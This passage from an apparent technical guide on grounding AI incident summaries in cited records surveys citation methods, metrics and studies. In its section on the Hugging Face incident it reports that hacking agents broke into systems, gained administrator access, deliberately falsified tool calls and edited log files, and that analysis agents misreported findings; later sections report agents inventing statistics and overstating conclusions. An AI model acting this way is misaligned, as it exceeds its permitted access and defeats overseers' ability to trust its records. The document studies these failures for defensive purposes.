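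Across all 64 cases, supplying the table raised Sonnet's agreement with the complete record from 46 to 49 and its grounded answers from 26 to 49. A test that scored only agreement would have missed most of the problem and made the table look barely worth storing.

Sonnet guessed correctly in 22 of 26 cases, but someone with only the same evidence can't tell which guesses are right, because the information needed to do so is missing. The obvious guess is also sometimes false. In four of the 28 cases, the table shows that the agent had cited none of the records containing the value. Such guesses rest on what agents usually do, so they will tend to fail when an agent did something unusual, which is often what an investigator is looking for.

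A second model's agreement doesn't help confirm an answer when neither model has seen the evidence that would establish it. Without the table, Sonnet and Luna gave the same unsupported answer in 11 of the cases where that answer matched the complete record. Neither had seen the binding. Both had made the same plausible inference from the same incomplete evidence, and a third model could easily do so too.

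A simple program that matched text and joined tables gave the justified answer in all 64 cases, with or without the binding table. Without the table, it correctly declined to decide the 28 cases that needed it. The perfect score is unsurprising because the researchers had derived the reference answers by similar mechanical rules, but it does show that ordinary code can do this check. Each model still gave 15 ungrounded answers out of 64 when given the table. In these answers, the models included an extra record or declined to decide a question that the table settled. It makes sense to let code resolve the identifiers and use a model only to judge what the records mean.

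An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests that a citation without its binding can be worse than no citation. When the readers received only the tool log, both correctly declined to answer the citation question in all 64 cases. After the researchers added the agents' own accounts, which contained identifiers but no table, Luna made 27 unsupported assertions and Sonnet made 28. When the researchers replaced identifiers like in-3 with random strings, in case the names encouraged guessing, Luna's unsupported assertions in the 28 cases fell from 21 to 14, but Sonnet's stayed at 26.

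The study covers one simulated banking environment and 13 tasks, and no human investigators took part. With the tasks weighted equally, the table raised the share of grounded answers by 32 percentage points for Sonnet (95% interval 15 to 51) and 14 points for Luna (0.3 to 30), so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Both models answered each question once per condition with extended reasoning switched off, and either might abstain more often with it on. The researchers removed the bindings themselves, so the results don't show how often real systems lose them.

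### How investigators read the logs of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. The investigations that followed had far more records than people could read. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company used language-model agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. A later company account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), gives about 17,600 recovered actions in about 6,280 clusters. Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from logs on a code sandbox that the attacking agent had used.

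METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of method. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contracted researcher from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs, most of them extremely long, and a copy of a message board where the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

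The researchers gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. For each stretch of transcript, the model listed the entries that showed a given behaviour, explained each one and rated its importance. Other agents read the highest-rated entries and a random sample, then wrote up conclusions. The researchers read selected passages themselves. A finding could therefore be traced to a transcript entry, but METR reports that checking was hard, because the entries made little sense out of context and the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while drafting a figure. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

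METR also tested whether the transcripts were complete. The researchers drew 100 random messages from the board and had an agent search for the tool call that wrote each one. It found the exact call for 93 messages. For six more, it found an agent that had probably written the message but not the specific call, mostly because the transcript had ended early or was missing a section. An earlier, smaller set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion, was much less complete. METR could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack to that set, and a more detailed search by OpenAI raised this to six. A summary based on that set could have missed most of what happened even if all its citations were correct.

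The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The researchers reconstructed the missing times from moments when an agent saw the time, for example in a website's reply, and estimated the times of the actions in between. They then hid about 139,000 known times one by one and predicted each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. The test over-represents stretches where known times are close together, so the errors elsewhere are probably larger. The estimates are accurate enough to establish which day something happened, but not always which of two actions a minute apart came first.

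METR estimates that over 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that an agent had deliberately falsified. A hash computed when the system saved those transcripts would still match today, so a matching hash does not show that the tool calls are real. The falsifications METR found were small and obvious tests, though METR acknowledges that a successful enough one might leave no trace. Agents also edited log files they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts METR read, because a separate mechanism had recorded them.

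The copy of the message board is less certain to be unaltered. OpenAI made it on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted the board. METR considers it unlikely that the agents altered the messages in any way that matters, but could not rule it out.

OpenAI's accounts describe more briefly how the logs were read. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company used its monitoring tools to review the agents' reasoning, actions and outputs. OpenAI's technical report adds that the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, and that staff preserved the storage of a server that agents had compromised before the attack on Hugging Face. None of the report's ten main sections focuses on how investigators tied their findings to individual records.

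## Writing the summary so that every claim carries its source

Once the system has stored the records, the agent has to connect each claim to the records that support it. It can do this before starting to write, while writing each sentence, after finishing the text, or by filling in a fixed form. Each method tends to produce different errors.

| Method | Procedure | Main cost | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
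| Citing while writing | The model writes each claim and its citation together | The model has to keep to a citation format while composing | Missing citations, or a related record that doesn't support the claim |
| Writing first, citing afterwards | The model writes the text, then a second pass searches the records for support | Another pass over the text and the records | A record that resembles the claim but doesn't support it |
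| Quoting first | The model copies out passages, then writes only from them | An extra reading step | Altered quotations, lost context, or a conclusion that goes beyond the quotations |
| Filling a structured report | Software extracts facts into fields, and a template or model turns them into text | Somebody has to build the extraction for each kind of record | Missing context, or an accurate copy of a wrong field |

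### Citing during or after writing

According to *C²-Cite* (2026), citing while writing is efficient because it takes a single pass, but it depends on how well the model follows the prompt's format. Citing afterwards works with models that haven't been trained to cite, but the second stage takes more computation.

*Topological Attribution Distance (TAD)* (2026), a study of incident logs, includes a prompt for adding citations to a finished response. The model receives the logs and its own response, and must tag every sentence with all the logs that support it. It may not leave any factual claim uncited. No record supports C6, "Customers were notified", so the model would have to disobey the prompt or attach an irrelevant record. A safer prompt would let it mark the claim as unsupported.

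Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared four methods of each type on four datasets. They scored correctness as the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the model's citations that are correct and R is the share of the expected citations that it produced. They also reported "coverage", by which they mean the share of expected citations that appear in the response, not the share of facts that appear in a summary. The paper highlights these results:

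| Dataset | While writing: coverage | While writing: correctness | Afterwards: coverage | Afterwards: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 37% | 21% | 75% | 42% |
| LongBench-Cite | 65% | 12% | 78% | 12% |
| REASONS | 97% | 27% | 99% | 26% |
| FEVER | 27% | 94% | 74% | 75% |

These figures show a clear trade-off between coverage and correctness only for FEVER, a collection of short factual claims, although Saxena and colleagues describe the trade-off as consistent. On ALCE, a question-answering benchmark, citing afterwards scored higher on both measures. The FEVER result is also hard to interpret. The paper defines coverage and recall in nearly the same words, but a method with 27% recall could not have an F1 above 43%, even if every citation were correct. The two measures must therefore count different things, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

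Two annotators from a university library checked samples of the output. They found adequate support for every claim in 78% of responses when citations were added afterwards and 69% when they were added during writing. They found fabricated or out-of-collection citations in 37% and 41%, respectively. Nearly all the methods used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems. The timing of citations mattered less than access to the right sources. Adding a search step to the method that cites during writing raised correctness on FEVER from 27% to 77%.

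Finding the right document is easier than finding the right passage in it. In FullCite, a framework from Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, the model must follow every claim with a document identifier and a verbatim quotation. The researchers tested three ways of enforcing this:

- Prompting asks the model to quote exactly.
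- Constrained decoding lets the model choose only words that fit the citation format and, inside a quotation, only words from the source. After a failure the system starts again, up to three times, and discards an answer that still fails.
- Repair replaces an inexact quotation with the most similar passage in the document that the model named.

On the question-answering set ASQA, the small model Qwen3-8B had an F1 score for passages of 12.8 out of 100 with prompting, 55.1 with constrained decoding and 61.9 with repair. Repair helped less on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 6.2 to 24.2, but the score of another model, Gemma 3 12B, fell from 28.8 to 20.9. Repair guarantees that the quotation is real, but the replacement passage may not support the claim.

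The researchers also tried writing first and searching afterwards. This method scored 93.7 for finding the right document on ASQA, but the average question came with only 1.6 documents to choose from. On BioASQ, with five documents per question, it scored 47.4. Position also affected the choice, with 81.8% of FullCite's BioASQ citations going to the first two documents. An incident agent that always lists alerts before customer tickets might neglect the tickets for the same reason.

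### Quoting before writing

An agent that quotes first copies out the passages relevant to a question, and software compares each copy with the stored record. The model then writes with only those passages in its context. Neither Saxena and colleagues nor Yeginbergen and colleagues tested this procedure by itself, so the main argument for it is that software can easily check a quotation.

The extraction prompt in *Attribution Gradients* (2025), a system for examining cited answers, would suit the copying step. It instructs GPT-5.1 to copy exactly every passage in a research paper for or against a given statement. A passage is usually one sentence, but can be longer if the context requires it. The request for contrary passages is especially useful because, for the question of double charges in the payment incident, it should retrieve the ticket in R7, which C5 leaves out.

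Quoting first does not prevent the error in C3, because the model can copy a quotation accurately and still leave out "I think" when it writes the claim. The writing step also cannot recover a record that the copying step missed, such as R7.

### What a citation interface guarantees

A model that writes its own source identifiers can write one that does not exist. OpenAI's *Citation Formatting* advises developers to have the model write only a stable source identifier and to let their own software find the lines to highlight. Asking the model for both the identifier and the lines too early tends to cause formatting errors. The guide also recommends citation markers similar to those used in OpenAI's training.

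ServiceNow's *Citations in AI agents* (2026) describes an arrangement like this for agents that retrieve similar incidents and help articles. The model generates the citations, but the web addresses come from tool results, and the model is instructed not to invent any citations. The product hides malformed addresses, but that check would not catch a valid address that leads to the wrong incident.

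With Anthropic's *Citations*, the developer supplies the documents and Anthropic's software extracts the cited text. In Anthropic's example, the citation contains the sentence "The sky is blue.", the document's number, and the sentence's start and end positions, 20 and 36. Anthropic guarantees that each citation points to a real place in a supplied document, and does not bill for the quoted text as output. In the company's own evaluations, the feature chose the most relevant quotations more often than prompting did.

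A citation to R3 would satisfy this guarantee without supporting C3. The interface also doesn't guarantee a citation for every claim. In its instructions for extracting fields from a document, Anthropic tells developers to check that each field has a value and at least one citation.

Some interfaces return a position in the answer rather than in the source. Cohere's *RAG Citations* shows a citation that marks the words "Emperor penguins" in the reply and attaches the whole snippet behind them. For tool results, Cohere attaches the complete output of the call. This is convenient when the output is a one-line temperature reading, but when a log query returns a long output, the reader still has to find the relevant line. OpenAI's file search can return even less. An OpenAI engineer, replying to axelrothing in *How to handle file citations with the new Responses API?*, explained that the number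 attached to a citation marks where it belongs in the answer. The citation they were discussing named a file but contained no passage from it.

### How much text to cite

A citation to a single line is quick to open but may lack context, while a citation to a whole document leaves the reader to search it. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested sizes between these extremes by dividing long documents into blocks of k sentences, with k from 1 to 32, and asking four models to answer questions and cite the blocks. The models always received the whole document, so only the division changed.

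Larger blocks naturally contain more evidence, so the researchers compared only claims with similar amounts of cited text. They measured this amount as

V = number of cited blocks × k.

Two cited blocks of eight sentences each give V = 16, as do sixteen single sentences. For each claim, another model judged what share of the cited blocks was relevant (precision) and whether the blocks together supported the claim (recall). The researchers combined precision and recall into an F1 score.

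Single sentences never gave the best citation score. The best block size was four to eight sentences in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and text amount, and 16 to 32 sentences in the other four. For Llama 3.3 70B, when claims cited 8 to 15 sentences, the score rose from 0.372 with single sentences to 0.667 with blocks of eight. Moving from single sentences to the block size with the best citations hardly changed answer correctness, with differences between −2.3% and +4.4% across the four models.

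The best block size also depended on the task. When claims cited 16 to 31 sentences, Llama 3.3 70B did best with blocks of four on questions that combined facts from different places, and with blocks of 16 when summarizing government reports. An incident summary involves both tasks. A claim about the order of two events needs short passages from separate records, while a claim about a long discussion may need a continuous section of it.

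Precision favors larger blocks because one relevant sentence makes the whole block count as relevant. For one model, it rose from 0.31 with blocks of two sentences to 0.85 with blocks of 16. Wang and colleagues reply that recall does not have this bias, yet usually peaks before the largest block size. This shows that larger blocks aren't always better, but much of the improvement may still come from the lenient precision score.

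The study did not measure how long people take to check citations of each size. Citing single sentences did not always keep the evidence short. Some claims cited 8 to 15 separate sentences, typically about nine, and the judge found only 30% to 39% of those sentences relevant. The researchers also checked 200 statements by hand. Their impression was that they often had to read beyond very short citations, and that with very long ones they spent most of their effort finding the relevant part.

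The test documents included no logs, so four to eight lines is not a rule for incident records. A log line with its own timestamp can support C1 alone, but a message such as "yes, that was it" has to be cited with the question before it. It is reasonable to cite the shortest passage that supports the claim by itself, if the interface allows passages of that length. Anthropic's splits plain text and PDFs into sentences but leaves custom blocks whole, so a developer can make one log line or one short conversation the citable unit.

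### A structured report with a check before release

A structured report constrains the model by giving it extracted facts instead of raw logs. *Automated Post-Incident Policy Gap Analysis via Threat-Informed Evidence Mapping* (Oh, Yong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for reviewing security policies after an attack. A fixed program converts Windows event logs into a table before GPT-4o reads them. Each finding links a pattern in the log to a policy clause. For example, repeated failed logins are linked to a rule that allows too many attempts. The researchers tested the system on one simulated attack and did not measure how accurate the links were or how much time it saved.

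*DeepFaith* adds a check after the writing step. Its worked example is an attacker who steals passwords from one computer and uses them to run commands on a database server. The system then proceeds as follows:

1. It serialises the evidence, which means that fixed code turns it into text fields. The evidence includes probabilities for each stage of the attack, important events and times, the defensive action taken and the reason for it. In the example, the most likely stage is lateral movement, or spreading between machines, with a probability of 0.78.
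2. It builds a prompt from the task instructions, these fields and a ban on unsupported claims. The prompt also includes the stage probability, so that the model can word uncertain reports more cautiously.
3. Llama 2 13B writes a short report with a summary, a timeline and the reason for the defensive action.
4. The system splits the report into claims and looks for each one among the facts in the evidence. The score F is the number of matched claims divided by the number of all claims.
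5. If F is below 0.8, the system generates the report again. Otherwise the report goes to the analyst.

The full system scored an average of 0.92, compared with 0.68 for the same model with a plain prompt. The reported fall in unsupported claims from 0.32 to 0.08 is the same result expressed as 1 − F. The researchers also removed one component at a time:

| Version | Share of claims supported | Share of events with a time found in the evidence |
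|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Without confidence-based wording | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Without time constraints | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Without the final check | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Without the structured prompt | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Without serialisation | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Without conditioning on support | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Plain prompt | 0.68 | 0.60 |

Most of the improvement came before the final check, which added 0.06. Conditioning on support made the largest difference, although the model received no extra training. The training formula is a design goal, which the method approximates with prompts, short outputs and the final check.

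Much of the evidence behind these scores consists of other models' conclusions. One model estimates the stage of the attack and another chooses the defensive action. A report that repeats a wrong stage estimate still counts as supported, so the scores do not establish that 92% of the claims were true, or even that they followed from raw records. In the example, the evidence supports "the model rated lateral movement most likely, at 0.78", but not "the attacker was moving between machines".

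The evaluation also uses the same score, F, that the system uses for its final check. Rejecting reports with a low F will tend to raise the average F, even if the score misses important errors. Having analysts read the reports independently could have tested whether it does, but the paper doesn't report such a reading.

Another reason to doubt the score is that one comparison system, a template that copied fields straight from the evidence, scored only 0.72, though nearly all its claims should have been supported. The paper defines unsupported claims and invented events the same way, as claims that match no fact in the evidence, yet the template's reports had 28% unsupported claims and only 5.2% invented events. Either the two counts differ in some unexplained way, or the matching rejects some accurate text. In the second case, part of the rise from 0.68 to 0.92 may reflect wording that was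 easier to match. The template's clearer weakness was its 22.5% rate of missing important evidence.

The threshold is too lenient for a summary in which one false sentence can do harm. The report in the worked example passed with a score of 0.83 because five of its six claims were supported. A corrected payment summary that still contained C5, "No customer was charged twice", would also score 0.83 and pass. Checking each claim separately would catch C5 even if the other five claims were supported.

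The researchers did not test whether the attack-stage probabilities behind the confidence-based wording are calibrated. These probabilities also apply only to the stage, so they can't justify confident wording about a time, a cause or a customer.

### Measurements that an engineer can run again

*Log-Insight* (Garcia-Hernandez, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Huawei that copies measurements from the logs into the report without asking the model to paraphrase them. The services it works with can produce over two million log lines in half an hour, but the model can read only 46,000 characters per request, so ordinary code does most of the selection.

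The code samples the logs, groups similar messages and separates errors from successes. It then looks for values that are much more common among the errors. Let p be the share of error logs that contain a value and q the share of success logs that contain it. The code flags the value if

p > 0.01 and p / (q + ε) > 3,

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. In the paper's example, one server address appears in 15.3% of error logs and in none of the success logs. The report states the address and both percentages exactly as the code calculated them. An engineer can query the log database and check the numbers in under 30 seconds.

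A percentage calculated by a stored query is better evidence than a model's account of the same logs, because the reader can repeat the calculation. Engineers at Huawei gave this as the main reason they adopted the system. The stored query should include its time range and any sampling it used, since the same search over different rows can return a different percentage.

The model still writes the explanation, and it can overstate what a correct number shows. In the paper's example, the code found that one software version appeared in 26.5% of the error logs and none of the success logs. The model wrote that the version was "responsible for 26.5% of errors", but the measurement doesn't show that the version caused them. The version might run only on the servers with the fault.

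Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues ran the system ten times on each of 11 past incidents. It listed the correct cause among its first three hypotheses in over 90% of the runs and missed it entirely in four. In two of those four, the code had found the right signal but the model gave it too little weight. The researchers are testing a step that makes the model list the evidence for each claim before writing the text. They did not measure the accuracy of the supporting evidence in the reports, so the results show only how well the system finds causes.

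### Rewriting C3, C5 and C6

The last step is to make each sentence no stronger than its evidence. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, identify five ways in which a claim can exceed a relevant source:

| Change | Source | Overstated claim |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | Two events occurred together | One caused the other |
| Certainty | Something may be true | It is true |
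| Scope | One group or place | All groups or places |
| Time | True on a certain date | True now |
| Number | A range or limit | An exact value |

C4 avoids the last of these mistakes. R5 shows that the errors were gone by 10:41, so "recovery by 10:41" is accurate, but "recovery at 10:41" would be too exact. C3 makes two of the mistakes by overstating both the certainty and the relation.

A general instruction to check support may not catch overstated claims. Wang and colleagues gave four models 198 justified claims, each paired with a slightly overstated version. When asked an ordinary question about support, the models failed to score the justified claim higher in 47.2% of judgments. A prompt that explicitly asked about the strength of the claim reduced this to 24.5%. The question about strength also belongs in the instructions for writing the summary, though the study tested models as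 judges rather than writers.

The three faulty claims can now be rewritten using only R1 to R7:

| Claim | Original text | Rewritten text with citations |
|---|---|---|
| C3 | The deployment exhausted the connection pool | An engineer suspected the connection pool (R3). The available records do not establish the cause (R1–R7). |
| C5 | No customer was charged twice | A search of the payment log for double charges timed out (R6). One customer reported a double charge (R7). The available records do not settle whether any customer was charged twice (R6, R7). |
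| C6 | Customers were notified | The available records do not show whether anyone notified customers (R1–R7). |

Each sentence has its own citation because R6 and R7 support different statements. R7 is a ticket, which shows that a customer reported a double charge, but only the payment log or the bank could confirm the double charge itself. Changing C5 to "One customer was charged twice" would therefore replace one unsupported claim with another.

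The new C6 is an abstention, and it cites all seven records because a reader must check them all to confirm that none settles the question. It is also safer than "Customers were not notified", since a notice might be in an email system the agent never searched. Deleting C6 would remove the false claim but would also hide an open question from the people responsible for notifying customers.

The rewrite of C3 omits a claim that later proved true, because R1 to R7 did not establish it. When the investigation finds better evidence, the team can add the cause and cite the new record. The old confidence values do not carry over to the rewritten claims. The 0.90 for C3 expressed confidence that the deployment had exhausted the pool, not that an engineer had suspected it.

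## Testing whether the cited records support each claim

A support check needs only a claim and the records it cites, so a team can run it on the day of the incident, before any investigation ends. It has five steps:

1. Split the summary into claims.
2. Resolve each citation by looking up its identifier in the binding table.
3. Fetch the record as the system stored it during the agent's run.
4. Decide whether the cited records, taken together, support the claim.
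5. Aggregate the verdicts into scores for the whole summary.

For C5, "No customer was charged twice", the binding table maps R6 to the query that timed out, so the claim fails at the fourth step. C6 has no citation, so it fails without the need to fetch any records.

Looking up a cited record can expose an error before anyone judges whether the record supports the claim. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three open-source deep research systems, in which several agents search the web and write a long report with citations. One system, MS-Agent, sometimes cited the number of an internal note instead of a source document. A judge who saw only the note's text might have accepted the claim, but a reader of the report could not have opened the note.

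For the third step, Hirsch and colleagues took the documents from each run's log instead of fetching the pages again. They could also use the log to identify invented web addresses, since the system had never retrieved them.

### How splitting changes the score

C4 reads "A rollback at 10:33 was followed by recovery by 10:41". A program could keep it whole or split it into three claims: a rollback took place at 10:33, the service had recovered by 10:41, and the recovery came after the rollback. R4 and R5 support all three. Splitting C4 raises the share of supported claims from 50% (three of six) to 63% (five of eight) without any change to the summary.

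Splitting can also remove words that a claim needs. The corrected version of C3, "An engineer suspected the connection pool", follows from R3, but a careless split could turn it into "the connection pool was at fault", which R3 doesn't support. Wallat and colleagues describe an answer with a citation attached only to the word "novel", so a judge can't tell what to check. The same answer cites three documents for a book title that the user had typed, and none for the fact the user asked about. Trivial citations like these can dominate a score that averages over all citations.

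*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) requires each extracted claim to keep its original direction, confidence, scope and qualifications. In an incident summary, words like "because" and "after" should also stay in the same claim as the events they connect, since the connection is often the part the records don't support.

The checker must also decide which sentences need a citation. A judge prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) exempts introductions, transitions and sentences that sum up claims already cited. A factual claim that needs a citation but lacks one gets a recall score of zero. If a judge mistook C6, "Customers were notified", for a closing remark, the payment summary's score would rise from 3/6 to 3/5. A team that compares two agents should therefore set these rules in advance and store the list of claims with the scores.

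### Citation recall, precision and F1

The measures grew out of earlier work on attribution. Rashkin and colleagues called a statement Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) if a reader would agree that it holds "according to" the source, and had people judge this. FActScore, by Min and colleagues, split a text into atomic facts and measured the share that a trusted source such as Wikipedia supported, regardless of what the text cited. ALCE, the question-answering benchmark by Gao and colleagues, scored a text's own citations automatically with an entailment model, which is trained to decide whether one passage follows from another.

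*DOCLENS* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a method for evaluating medical texts, states the definitions formally. Let s be a claim and C the set of records it cites.

- The recall of s is 1 if C supports s, and 0 otherwise.
- The precision of a citation c is 1 if C supports s and, in addition, either c supports s alone or the other records in C no longer support s without c. Otherwise it is 0.

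Citation recall is the average over all claims, and citation precision is the average over all citations. The payment summary gives these results:

| Claim | Records cited | Do they support the claim together? | Citations that count as precise |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | R1 | Yes | R1 |
| C2 | R2 | Yes | R2 |
| C3 | R3 | No | None |
| C4 | R4, R5 | Yes | R4, R5 |
| C5 | R6 | No | None |
| C6 | None | No | None |
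| Total | 6 citations | 3 of 6 claims | 4 of 6 citations |

Recall is therefore 3/6 = 0.50 and precision is 4/6 = 0.67. Their harmonic mean is

F1 = 2 × 0.67 × 0.50 / (0.67 + 0.50) = 0.57.

Neither R4 nor R5 supports C4 alone, but under the rule about removing a citation, both count as precise because C4 loses its support if either is removed. A checker that judged one record at a time would reject both, and only two of the six citations would pass.

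Splitting C4 into its three parts also changes these scores. If each part keeps both citations, R5 is redundant for the time of the rollback and R4 for the time of the recovery. Precision then falls to 6/10, recall rises to 5/8, and F1 rises from 0.57 to 0.61.

Different measures can also have the same name. Schreieder and colleagues found 300 evaluation metrics in their survey of research on cited text. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, a citation counts toward precision if the source contains some key points of the statement. R3 doesn't support C3, but it would probably pass under that rule because it mentions the connection pool. A published precision score is therefore hard to interpret without its definition.

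An agent can also raise F1 by leaving out claims. Deleting C3, C5 and C6 would raise the payment summary's F1 to 1.00, but it would no longer mention the possible double charge. Detecting that omission requires a test of coverage.

### Citations that open but do not support the claim

A citation can lead to a real, relevant page that doesn't support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026) tests for this. The researchers had agents built on 14 models write reports with citations on 130 research questions from two benchmarks. A parser then paired each sentence with its citations, and other software fetched the cited pages. For each pair, the researchers recorded whether the link worked, whether a judge model found the page relevant, and whether a judge model found the facts supported.

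The strongest models had working links in over 94% of cases and relevant pages in over 80%, but only 39% to 77% of their cited claims passed the fact check. Seven of the 14 models illustrate the range:

| Model | Link worked | Page was relevant | Passed the fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
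| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

In a separate experiment, the researchers varied the maximum number of tool calls. The share of claims that passed the fact check fell as the agents could search more:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
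| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. With more passages in its context, a model may merge facts from several sources or attach a fact to the wrong one. This explanation is plausible, but some features of the test could give even good citations low scores.

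When a passage ends with a citation, the parser also assigns that citation to the uncited sentences before it. Suppose the payment summary read "Customers were notified. No customer was charged twice (R6)." The parser would assign R6 to both sentences and record two failed citations. The writer may well have meant one citation to cover the whole passage, but the parser can't distinguish that case from one where the earlier sentence has no source.

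The test also judges each claim-source pair separately, so C4 would fail twice, once against R4 and once against R5. Reports based on more searching probably contain more sentences that combine sources, so this rule could explain part of the decline. The researchers did not test that possibility.

Long pages may have caused further failures. For the relevance check, the system cut each page to its first 5,000 characters. The paper doesn't specify whether the fact check used the same limit. If it did, any evidence past the limit would have counted as missing.

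The fact check either passes or fails each claim. A claim fails if the source contradicts it, if the source doesn't contain the fact, or if the judge is uncertain. An incident team would want to distinguish these cases, because a contradicted claim needs correction, while a person needs to read the record when the judge is uncertain.

The judge is the least documented part. The researchers adjusted it after manually reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts, but they don't name the judge model or report how often it agreed with people. The number of questions is also unclear. The reported shares of runs that produced valid citations, 83.3% for one model and 96.7% for another, match 25 and 29 out of 30 but no whole number out of 130.

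These problems make the absolute percentages uncertain. The contrast between working links and supported claims is more reliable, because a judge would have to wrongly reject a very large share of good citations to produce it. *DeepResearch Bench*, one of the two benchmarks that supplied the questions, has its own citation check, which gives much higher scores. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), they range from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The two checks were applied to different systems, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference in scores comes from the design of the checks.

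### Wrong citations and missing evidence

A claim with a bad citation may still have good evidence elsewhere. Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, detect this by filling in two grids for each answer, with a row for each statement and a column for each source. One grid marks the sources that the statement cites. The other marks the sources that support it, cited or not. They define

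citation accuracy = supporting citations / all citations,

citation thoroughness = supporting citations / all pairs in which a source supports a statement.

If C1 cited R2 by mistake, the grids would show that R1 supports C1, and the agent would only need to change the citation. No record supports C6, so the agent has to change the claim.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to public search and research services, with results as of August 27, 2025:

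| Service | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements that no listed source supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 web search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

The results for Perplexity are hard to reconcile. On average, they imply about six citations per answer, three or four of them accurate, but fewer than one supported relevant statement in every five answers. The accurate citations may belong to statements that the judge set aside as irrelevant, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The judge's verdicts also correlated at only 0.62 with human labels on 100 checks. The high rates of unsupported statements are therefore weak evidence, and the services have changed since the study.

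Singha Roy and colleagues tested newer systems in October 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They looked for conclusions that have some support but are stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole. For each conclusion in a report, one agent searches all the documents the report cites for supporting evidence, and another searches them for evidence that limits or contradicts the conclusion. The system groups the findings by topic, and a judge model scores the overstatement from 1 (none) to 5. The researchers treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading. On ResearcherBench, one of their four sets of questions, the results were:

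| System | Conclusions scored 3 or more | Conclusions scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

In every combination of system and question set, at least 22% of the reports' main conclusions scored 3 or more. This figure doesn't apply to simple factual statements. Limited reading may be part of the cause, since Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

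Searching for contrary evidence would help with C3 and C5, but this version searches only documents that the report cites, so it would miss R7, the uncited ticket that contradicts C5. An incident team can avoid this by searching all the stored records, which are far fewer than the pages on the web.

### Finding the step that lost the evidence

A low score for the final text doesn't identify the cause. Hirsch and colleagues traced each failure back through the system by comparing an agent's output with the inputs that agent had received. They distinguished four errors:

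- The output contains something the inputs don't support.
- The output relies on input that had no citation.
- The output has support in cited input but drops the citation.
- The output keeps some of the citations it needs but not all.

Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model. The agent that assembled AI-Q's final report introduced 84.7% of the errors in it, mostly missing or incomplete citations. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors were unsupported content. Its final agent often attached an invented, precise statistic to a source that didn't contain it.

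Summaries of single documents were the most reliable output. MS-Agent made mistakes in 0.9% of the sampled sentences in these summaries, and TrajectoryKit in 14.9%. When AI-Q summarized all the results of a search together, the rate was 62.0%. An incident agent might therefore avoid some errors by summarizing each log separately before combining the summaries, though the three systems used different models and the study included no logs.

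The researchers then replaced AI-Q's intermediate notes with snippets from the original pages and, in a separate test, told the final agent not to use information without a citation. Each change raised recall from 64.5% to about 70% on 50 questions. The standard errors were three to four percentage points, so the gains could be partly due to chance, but both changes are easy to try.

### Deciding whether a record supports a claim

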